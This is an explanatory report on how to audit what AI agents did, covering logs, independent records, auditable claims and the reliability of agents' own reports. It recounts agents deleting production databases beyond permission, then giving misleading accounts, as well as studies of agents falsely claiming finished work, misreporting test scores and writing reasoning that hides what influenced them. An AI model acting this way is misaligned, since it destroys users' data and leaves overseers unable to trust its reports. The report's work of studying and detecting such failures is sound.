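# Independent records and vendor logs as evidence of what an AI system did

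## Who writes the records of what an AI system did

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, databases or program code, as well as producing text. When an agent does damage, or when a customer or regulator doubts what a company says about its agent, somebody has to work out what the agent did. Usually nobody was watching, so they have to rely on records. Most of these records come from the parties whose conduct is in question: the *operator*, the organisation that deploys and runs the agent, and the *vendor*, the company that supplied the product or the model.

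A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the *harness*, passes it messages, carries out the actions it requests and usually records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the software adds to and does not overwrite.

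Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms in *Auditable Agents*. *Accountability* is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system kept to its policy and who is responsible if it did not. *Auditability* is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that determination. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues argue that accountability is impossible without auditability. A company that hires excellent auditors can still get no answer if nobody kept the evidence.

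### One email, six records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents. At 10:02 on 4 March 2026, the agent emails a document to an outside address. Three systems log something about the email within four seconds, and it can leave three more traces.

One record is the agent's own words, such as the chat message "I have sent the summary". The model generates that message, but it survives only if the harness saves it, so whoever controls the harness can cut or reword it. The model also has no access to the mail system beyond what the tool returns, so if the tool returned "success", the agent will normally report success, whatever the tool did.

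The harness log is fuller and typically holds the tool's name, the arguments (here the recipient and the attachment), the time and the tool's reply. The operator can usually edit this log, and on some platforms the agent can too, according to the essay *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest*. The harness cannot record what an outside tool does after it receives the request.

In September 2025 somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It let agents send email and imitated a genuine tool from the email service Postmark. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. One added line of code sent a blind copy of every message to an outside server. Koi, the security company that found the line, sells protection against such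 packages. It reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool. The agent received a normal success message after each call, so a harness log of those runs would contain the intended recipient and the success message but no sign of the copy. Koi and Postmark both told users to check their email logs.

If the model runs on another company's servers, that company, the *model provider*, may have a copy of the call, meaning the text the harness sent and the model's reply, which includes the request to send the email. The operator cannot alter this copy. In one set of experiments, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched byte for byte a log they had kept outside the harness. The provider could alter its copy, which matters when the complaint is about the model. The copy also covers only the traffic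 with the model, so it contains the request to send an email but often no reliable evidence of whether the harness carried it out. If the harness gave the model a false tool result, the provider's copy contains that false result too. If a firm runs the model on its own machines, there is no provider's copy.

Some firms use an *authorization server* to issue and log permissions. Each permission is a *grant* stating what the agent may do and for whom. In Zhao's example, the firm's identity team runs this server. Three seconds before the agent's own log entry, the server logs that a named user approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The team running the agent cannot change that entry, though the identity team could. The entry does not establish that the agent used the grant, or what the user understood when approving it.

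Many agents also have an approval button in their own chat window, but a click there is much weaker evidence because the agent's own software records it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft requires the agent to tie them to a grant from the server.

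In the example, the IT department keeps the log of the *mail gateway*, the server that the firm's outgoing mail passes through. The gateway logs the delivery one second after the agent's entry, with the recipient and a *hash* of the attachment (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) that the gateway computed itself. This is good evidence that this file went to this address, but poorer evidence of who sent it, because the gateway logs an account, which a person and the agent might share. The log also misses mail that bypasses the gateway, such as messages a tool sends directly through an outside email service.

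The recipient has the message itself and the log of the receiving server. Every server that receives a message must insert a "Received" line at the top of it, according to the internet mail standard as quoted in *what's not a trace field*, a message on an IETF mailing list. The sender cannot reach any of this material, but the recipient can edit all of it and may be the one bringing the complaint. The recipient also doesn't normally have the blind-copied addresses, the approval, or any reliable sign of whether a person or a program wrote the message.

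A signature from the sending side gives some protection against forgery by the recipient. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) sets out the standard method. The sending domain signs the message, and anyone who holds the message can fetch the domain's public key to check the signature. A valid signature ties the signed content to the domain but does not identify the author, whom the standard deliberately distinguishes from the signer. According to the standard, "message archiving is not a design goal", so the key may no longer be available when a dispute arises.

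An *independent record* is one that the party under examination neither writes nor can alter, so which of these records are independent depends on who is being examined. If the firm's auditors are examining the team that runs the agent, the records from the authorization server and the gateway are independent. Zhao treats them as independent, on the stated assumption that other teams run both servers and that the servers record accurately. If a client is suing the firm, those records are not independent, because both servers belong to the firm. The remaining records are the provider's copy and the recipient's mail, though the recipient may be the client who is suing.

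### Unchanged, complete, true, checkable

When asked what an agent did, a company may answer "we have logs". This answer conflates several questions, and a log can be good evidence on one of them and poor evidence on the rest.

*Integrity* means that entries have not changed since somebody wrote them. Nian and colleagues grade it in four steps, from weakest to strongest: logs that people can edit unnoticed, append-only logs, hash-chained logs (in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before), and signed logs. Integrity is useful but establishes rather little. Under the DKIM standard, for example, a valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since signing, but shows nothing else about the message's end-to-end integrity.

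*Completeness* means that every relevant event is in the record. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and this time a person approves it. If the log contains only the query and the final email, the entries can all be accurate and unaltered, but a reader cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or tried to get around one. Sealing the log does not help, because a seal covers only the entries that exist.

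A separate question is whether an entry is true, meaning that the event it describes happened. Financial auditors call this property occurrence, and Zhao follows their standards in testing it separately from completeness. A harness can write a false entry and then seal it. When Dai and colleagues made a harness do this, the seal still passed verification.

Finally, a record is *verifiable* if an outsider can check its integrity without trusting whoever keeps it. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another IETF draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) keep the store of records logically separate from the agent for the benefit of outsiders. They argue that an agent that logs its own actions can produce useful operating data but cannot, on its own, give a third party a record that nobody can later disown.

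A record can be verifiable without being independent. The table compares the two properties in a dispute between an operator and an outsider.

| Record | Independent of the operator? | Verifiable by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log, unsigned | No | No |
| Harness log with the operator's signature | No | Yes, within limits |
| Recipient's mail log, unsigned | Yes | Hardly: the outsider has to trust the recipient |
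| Recipient's mail log, with a fingerprint lodged with a third party at the time | Yes | Yes, from that time on |

An operator who holds the signing key can rewrite the whole harness log and sign it again, and only a fingerprint of the original log that someone else already holds would expose the change. The recipient's unsigned log is easy to forge and hard to authenticate. But if it contains an email that is missing from the signed harness log, the operator has to explain the discrepancy, and the signature doesn't help them do that.

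### The quarrel over first-party logs

*The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* argues that a record made only by the party that acted is a claim without evidence. The essay cites practices from older fields: outside auditors check a public company's books, several people document the handling of police evidence, and aircraft carry flight recorders because the pilot's account is not enough. It rejects the common reply that firms immediately copy their logs to a central store where nobody can alter them. It argues that the weakness lies in how the log is created, and that a secure store would preserve false entries along with true ones.

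The essay's second argument is more specific to AI. Human employees leave traces in badge readers, mail servers and file servers they don't control. An agent can make ten tool calls in two seconds through a single platform, and that platform may write the only log.

Some researchers who study agent audits take a similar view. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". The test system in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses only evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate.

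Some of these arguments apply more widely than others. The flight recorder comparison supports using a separate recorder more than using a separate company, because a flight recorder is independent of the pilot but sits in the airline's own aircraft. The point about single platforms fits an agent editing files in one workspace better than an agent sending email, which can cross several systems that the agent's team does not run.

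Defenders of first-party logs point out that the harness log can include the instructions the agent received, the documents it read beforehand and the attempts it abandoned, none of which the gateway or the recipient has. The best figures for this side come from Dai and colleagues, although they mainly argue for the other side. They gave three language models the harness's record of coding runs, and the models correctly named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. When given only the finished code, no model did so in more than 17% of runs.

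Other fields also rely on such records. Financial auditors start from the company's own books, and courts commonly admit records that a business keeps in the ordinary course of its work. The IETF draft on authorization requires tamper-evident audit logs. Zhao would also like standards to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action, and lists this as an addition still to be made.

The two sides are partly talking about different uses of a log. An engineer debugging their own agent has little reason to suspect that the log was falsified, and it is probably the best evidence they have. For someone in a dispute with the operator, the same log is an interested party's account, however detailed it is.

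Objections about cost and privacy are harder to answer. Keeping a second record requires running another system and storing more data. The added delay seems small. Nian and colleagues report that their own tool, which checks each action before it runs and writes signed records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But that figure measures an extra layer of software and does not include the cost of bringing in an outside party to keep the records.

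People who want outside records give the most candid account of the privacy risks. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that prompts and replies frequently contain personal data or business secrets, and that registering them with an outside log may expose them to people who weren't part of the conversation. The shared identifier that lets an auditor link records across services also lets those services link a user's activities. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash and storing the content elsewhere, though the registration still reveals that an interaction took place, and when. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that stronger evidence means more records, and more durable ones, and proposes reserving tamper-evidence for the records an audit depends on. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and selective recording, among other methods, but admit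 that they have not established which of them would leave enough detail for an audit.

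## Stating a claim that records can settle

How much detail an audit needs depends on what the auditor is trying to check, and companies are often vague about that. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 public claims from twelve AI model developers using only what the developer had published with it. By Chaudhury's criteria, 21% were directly verifiable. Claims about deployed agents can be just as vague. "A person approves every external email" doesn't specify which emails count, what period it covers, what counts as approval or whose records would show it.

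### What a claim has to name

Zhao calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent must follow, and which version of it;
- the scope, meaning the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
- the decision rule, which lays down what the records must show for each verdict.

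All four have to be specified before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise a firm could choose the policy version or the set of records that makes it look best after seeing the results. An auditor can't check a claim like "Our agent is safe" against the logs because it doesn't specify all four.

Existing rules don't supply the details needed to settle a claim from records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), calls for a "versioned, reviewable" policy but leaves its content and the criteria for compliance to each deployment. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't name the records that would settle a given claim.

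The method comes from financial audit. Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking other people's statements, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. Another standard, ISA 315, lists occurrence and completeness as separate properties. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its exam candidates that the tests for these run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks sales from the ledger and traces them back to invoices and customer orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the orders and looks for them in the ledger, because an auditor who starts only from the ledger will never find a sale that is missing from it. An agent's log corresponds to the ledger, but it is difficult to find something that corresponds to the orders.

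A claim that every action in scope met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise, it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

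The third verdict is older than AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) let each basic statement about a log be true, false or unknown, because real logs are incomplete. Nian and colleagues use "undecidable" for single actions. Zhao extends the term to claims about many actions, where the auditor also has to ask whether the list of actions is complete.

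### One month of email

Zhao works through an example with the invented firm whose agent emails documents. The example illustrates the method but provides no measurements, because the records were made up for teaching and nobody ran an agent.

Version 3 of the firm's policy P-7 covers emails with attachments sent outside the firm. Each email must be covered by a grant from the authorization server that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

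The claim "A person approves every external email" then becomes "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3." To check this claim, the operator supplies the agent's log, the identity team exports the grant log from the authorization server, and the IT department exports the delivery log from the mail gateway. If the gateway's log is complete for March, it is the evidence that no email is missing.

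The new claim is much narrower than the original, since it covers only emails with attachments and allows batch approval. This narrowness is a weakness of the method as well as a strength, because an operator could draft a claim so narrow that it is bound to pass and let readers assume the verdict covers the original claim. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original claim next to the rewritten one, so anyone who sees the worksheet can see the difference.

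Zhao then tests the claim in five states of the evidence. In state A, the auditor has only the configuration. It lets the agent send email to any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

State B adds the records of the 4 March email from the previous section. The logs of the authorization server, the agent and the gateway agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the user approved the grant before the agent sent the email. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

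State C concerns an email of 6 March to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under the user's account, but the entry lists no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, again with a matching hash. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface isn't one, so the verdict on the March claim is "contradicted". The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the records show only that the interface logged a confirmation under that account. They don't settle who is legally responsible.

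In state D, the agent's entry for another email names no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries across systems. A storage migration also destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have contained one, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor classifies this email as undecidable and reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

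In state E, the operator supplies a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes verification. It contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log contains four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, so it broke P-7 if the agent sent it, but the claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person. The auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, to identify the sender.

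The email in state C is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. Without it, the claim would still lack support while the emails in D and E remained unresolved. To avoid undecidable results, the operator should have the agent log the linking identifier on every send and the gateway record which program is sending.

### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao also proves that the difficulty is not peculiar to this firm. The proofs rest on a model with three main assumptions:

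- The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that it did not take.
- *Independent writers*, such as the gateway and the authorization server, record accurately whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of the account gave it.

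A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A *rule* takes some of the records and returns a verdict. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

All three corollaries use the same lemma. Suppose that a claim is true in one world and false in another, but a rule reads the same records in both. The rule must then return the same verdict in both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the worlds, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". For example, an agent's log might list emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out.

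Under the corollary on *coverage*, a sound rule never returns "supported" if every world could gain a violating action without changing the independent records that the rule reads. In a world where the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. In a world where the claim is true, suppose one violating action is added and the audited party omits it from its log. The log and the independent records are unchanged, but the claim is now false, so by the lemma the rule must return "undecidable". A rule that reads only the audited party's log always meets this condition, because it reads no independent records.

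The corollary on *authorization* concerns policies that require a person to approve each action together with the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. Suppose the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, perhaps because only the audited party recorded it or because the record leaves out the recipient. In a twin world where nobody gave the approval, the independent records can be the same because they never showed it. The audited party's log can also be the same, since under the model that party can invent approvals but not actions. So by the lemma, no sound rule returns "supported".

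According to Zhao, the successor to the IETF draft lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum could show that somebody approved sending an email, but not that they approved sending it to the press. The corollary doesn't require separate approval for each email, however. Zhao prefers approving a batch with stated limits, because that approval can still be checked and approving actions one at a time may encourage people to trust the machine too readily.

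The remaining corollary separates *integrity* from *completeness*. When the coverage corollary's condition holds, no signature, hash chain or independent checkpoint of the entries that the audited party submits can justify "supported". An unlogged action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so both verify whether or not the action took place, and the argument about coverage still holds.

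Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Suppose the records show an action within the scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions. It must also have lacked a grant, because a complete log would contain any grant that covered it. The action therefore broke the policy, and "contradicted" is correct however many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs records in which any violation would have shown up.

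Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, use the same kind of argument in another field. In their model, a verifier collects reports from several machines, and an adversary can delay or drop the reports but not forge them. They compare a run in which the adversary blocks the decisive report with a run in which the event never happened. The verifier receives the same messages in both, so if it must answer by a deadline, it needs a third verdict, "unknown", to avoid ever being wrong. In their experiments with a small robot swarm, a central monitor with only two verdicts gave a false all-clear in three of nine incidents, while their own protocol, which can also answer "unknown", gave none.

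### What the model leaves out

The corollaries give necessary but not sufficient conditions. Zhao notes that support would also need something such as a gateway that no action can bypass. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, goes further than a mail gateway by putting recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Its guarantee still holds only for channels that have a recorder, and the design has to make an assumption about the others.

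Much also depends on the assumption that independent writers are accurate. If a client sues the firm, the whole firm is the audited party and all three logs are its own. The coverage corollary then applies to the logs together, and none of them can support the March claim. The client could probably still use them to contradict the claim, since the firm has little reason to hide a grant that would clear it.

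The assumption that the audited party never records an action it did not take is also strong, since Dai and colleagues got a harness to write false entries. Dropping it does not weaken the three corollaries, because it only adds possible histories, which makes it harder for a rule to be sound. But dropping it does weaken the result about contradiction. In state C, the gateway shows only an account that a person might share, and the agent's own entry ties the email to the agent. If the harness could have invented that entry, the auditor would need to know which program connected to the gateway here too.

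Zhao has not tested the method but describes a suitable test. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent log, and re-sign the shortened agent log. They would count right and wrong verdicts and time each check. Without such a test, nobody knows how often auditors would reach the right verdict on real records, or how often they could report only "undecidable".

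### "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof"

Many people would object that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expired in July 2026, is a serious attempt to make such a log sufficient. Kamimura distinguishes integrity from completeness and tries to provide both. The framework arranges the log's entries in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose root changes if any entry changes. One kind of proof shows that a given entry is in the log, and another shows that a later state of the log only adds to an earlier one. Kamimura argues that requiring both proofs lets people detect attempts to omit records selectively.

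The proofs expose the removal of an entry as long as someone outside has kept an earlier root. But both proofs remain valid if an event was never recorded.

Kamimura also suggests numbering the records, which helps reveal entries that go missing after numbering. In the protocol of Kekatos and colleagues, each machine numbers its events and regularly reports the highest number so far, so a lost message leaves a visible gap. This works only if the machines report their own activity honestly, because a dishonest machine could leave an event out and give its number to the next one. Kekatos and colleagues accept that catching such a machine takes an independent witness.

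Entries can also disappear without dishonesty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds every decision to a hash chain. In a control experiment, Shaw let the database confirm entries before they had reached the disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing from the record, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, because losing the newest entries leaves a shorter but valid chain. Shaw detected the losses by comparing the chain with a separate record that the client kept.

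Shaw's remedy is to make the service write each decision to disk before it answers, and refuse to answer if it can't. In 70 runs with deliberate faults and 155,946 requests, all on one laptop, no decision that a client received was missing from the chain. This makes the record more complete, but only for calls that go through the service. The chain also contained 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. An entry therefore shows that the service made a decision, but not that the agent carried out the action.

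A tamper-evident log can still be missing events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) calls completeness "an explicit non-goal". Its recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on Zhao's result to make a related point: automatic checks can confirm that a record of a decision has the required form, but a false record can pass all of them.

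An auditor can settle much of the claim that "our logs are complete and tamper-proof". To check integrity, the auditor verifies the signatures with the signing keys and compares the hash chain with a checkpoint that another party holds. This can reveal edits made since the checkpoint, but it can't show that tampering is impossible, which is what "tamper-proof" literally means. To check completeness, the auditor compares the log in both directions with a record that the agent does not write. The auditor can't check whether the log is missing events that no second record covers. A careful firm would claim less, for example that its March log agrees with the gateway's log and with a checkpoint that a named outside party has held since 1 April.

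### The documented agent and the evaluated agent

Some common claims are about the system itself rather than a list of its actions. To test the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", Zhao compares identifiers in the record of a run with the versions in force for the model, the descriptions of its tools, and controls such as the approval gate. An agent with the same model but no approval gate would fail this test. However, the firm's documentation may not mention the gate. A draft documentation template from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

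Another example is "our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", meaning that it spots configurations that give an agent more access than its task needs. To check this, the auditor needs the exact version of what was evaluated, a rerun with every software version fixed, and a comparison with a trivial method on each source of data. Zhao's results show why the comparison matters. On a benchmark of 1,187 configurations from six sources, a set of five rules has an overall F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misses and false alarms) of 0.654, while a method that flags every configuration scores 0.601.

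The rules score between 0.411 and 0.961 depending on the source, and on two of the six sources they do slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source where they do best, a rule that looks only at the order of declarations in the configuration gets a perfect score, so a high score there mostly reflects how the data was assembled. A buyer who saw only the 0.654 would learn none of this, and even the full results don't show whether the rules would find excessive access in the buyer's own deployment.

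## Weighing the AI system's own account of its actions

Many people learn what an agent did from the agent itself. It may write out its reasoning as it works (its *chain of thought*), write a final report when it finishes, and answer questions about the task later. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the final report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work.

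A model generates its account of its actions from its *context*, the text it has been given so far, which usually includes the instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A final report therefore resembles a summary by somebody who has read the transcript. It may be accurate, but the model doesn't copy it from the log, and the harness doesn't normally check it against the log.

When someone asks an AI system "why did you do that?", the harness adds the question to the context and the model generates a new passage rather than retrieving a stored explanation, so the wording of the question can affect the answer. The answer can draw on the transcript if it is still in the context. If it isn't, the model will usually produce an answer anyway. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, published on AI Weirdness, describes asking ChatGPT about its advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which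 it had never given. *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that chatbots produce apologies because they echo the kinds of things people say.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted the live database. Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025) quotes the agent's first message about the loss, which suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The agent later wrote that it had changed the database without Lemkin's permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion in a post quoted in Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent's first message was misleading, but its later account was right about who deleted the data.

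Replit's agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. But Hackaday reported as fact that Replit had no rollback features. An investigator might count that article as a second source, when it probably just repeats the agent's mistake.

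The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is harder to check. A database log can show which command ran and when, but not whether anything like panic led to it. Lemkin also didn't publish the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't see what came before each of these statements.

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession and "the agent on the record, in writing".

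The reply leaves out how the agent was able to delete anything. The agent's request to Railway carried an access token, which Crane traced to a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Railway's version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane and Railway blame different things for the incident, but they agree about the request and the token. An investigator who relied on the agent's reply would have missed the token and its excessive permissions.

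The statement about guessing is also weak evidence of the agent's reasons. The agent may have relied on that assumption before it sent the request, or it may have generated a likely explanation when Crane asked for one. Any reasoning it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence.

### How often reports match the transcript

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and compared them with the conversation and tool records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, so some of these claims may have been true. The sessions came from developers who chose to log their work in public repositories, so the rate could differ inside companies.

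The same researchers also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded the problem. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after doing a good deal of real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". That line didn't show that the code was free of errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

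In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. They gave twelve models up to five review tasks each, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the models to report how they had scoped each review. They then used the tool calls to work out which files had reached the model, leniently counting a file as opened if the model received a single line unique to it.

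In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a false claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% ended with a report that didn't disclose the gap. The combined share of incomplete runs that ended in either way ranged from 59% to 96% depending on the model. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

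These figures come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested only five scenarios, and they made the collections of files large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rate from real coding sessions is probably a better guide to ordinary work, although the two studies count different things.

A separate experiment in the same study tested whether delegation helps by requiring agents to hand parts of the review to other agents. More runs covered every file, but when reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports did not disclose the gap, depending on the model.

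Agents also report success on tasks they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, checked agents' claims against the final state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed.

Agents can misreport their own test results too. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents build or improve other agents, describes a report in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two test tasks had scored zero in every round. The model's own development record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four results that had got worse, which the model had recorded for the round it delivered.

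Training may explain some of this. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the research group Transluce, which documented a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claiming actions it never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in the review tasks 93.6% of their incomplete runs were still misleading. The experiment didn't test whether training caused this.

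Most of these studies compare the system's reports with a transcript that the researchers had no particular reason to distrust. In a dispute with the operator, the transcript may come from the operator's own harness, so a report that matches it is much weaker evidence of what the system did.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what drove the answer. A common way to test this is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, researchers check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could change older models' answers without the models mentioning the bias in their explanations. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had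 influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They also varied by type of hint, with a low of 35.5%. The rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results that spanned 12.9 percentage points. The study doesn't cover the closed models that many companies use.

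Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A keyword search doesn't show whether the model credited the hint or merely mentioned it, a distinction that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also draws. Still, an investigator who has only the final answer probably lacks a lot of useful information.

Hint tests may be a hard case for monitoring written reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, on the MonitorBench benchmark, reasoning was easier to monitor when the deciding factor shaped the intermediate steps than when it mainly affected the final response. An agent that has to find a token, build a request and send it may need to write down more than a model choosing between four options. But reasoning about whether a task is finished can also be poor evidence. Advani found that the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking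 justified its claims of completion instead of verifying them.

Outsiders may not get the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked vendors' interfaces in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the raw text, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A model-generated summary is another generated account, and it may leave out the step that matters.

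### What the agent's account is good for

An agent's account can save an investigator a lot of searching by identifying a file, command or recipient that would be hard to find among thousands of log entries. In its reply in the PocketOS case, the agent mentioned a credential mismatch and a volume that might be shared between environments. Both are specific enough to check with the hosting company, whether or not the agent's explanation is right.

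Admissions of incomplete or failed work in a final report seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared the building agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it makes sense to investigate such admissions early.

An admission made under questioning deserves more caution, because the question may have prompted it. The Replit agent falsely admitted to destroying every version of the database.

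Written reasoning can also contain things that no outside system records, such as a plan the agent abandoned or its interpretation of an instruction. Suppose the agent in Zhao's example had written, before emailing the press, that it took the click in the chat window as permission. The mail gateway would not record this. The note would help the firm find out why the agent sent the email without a grant, but it wouldn't count as a grant.

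### Checking a report statement by statement

Different statements need different evidence. The table adapts the checks that Yang and colleagues propose for coding agents.

| Statement in the report | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "The task is done" | Which required parts and conditions did the agent cover? | The original request, the delivered files and the test results |
| "The check found no errors" | What did the check actually report? | The full output, including warnings |
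| "The fix is live" | Does the evidence concern this version, in this place? | The repository's history and the hosting service's deployment record |
| "The failure was caused by X" | Could something else explain it? | A test that separates the possible causes |

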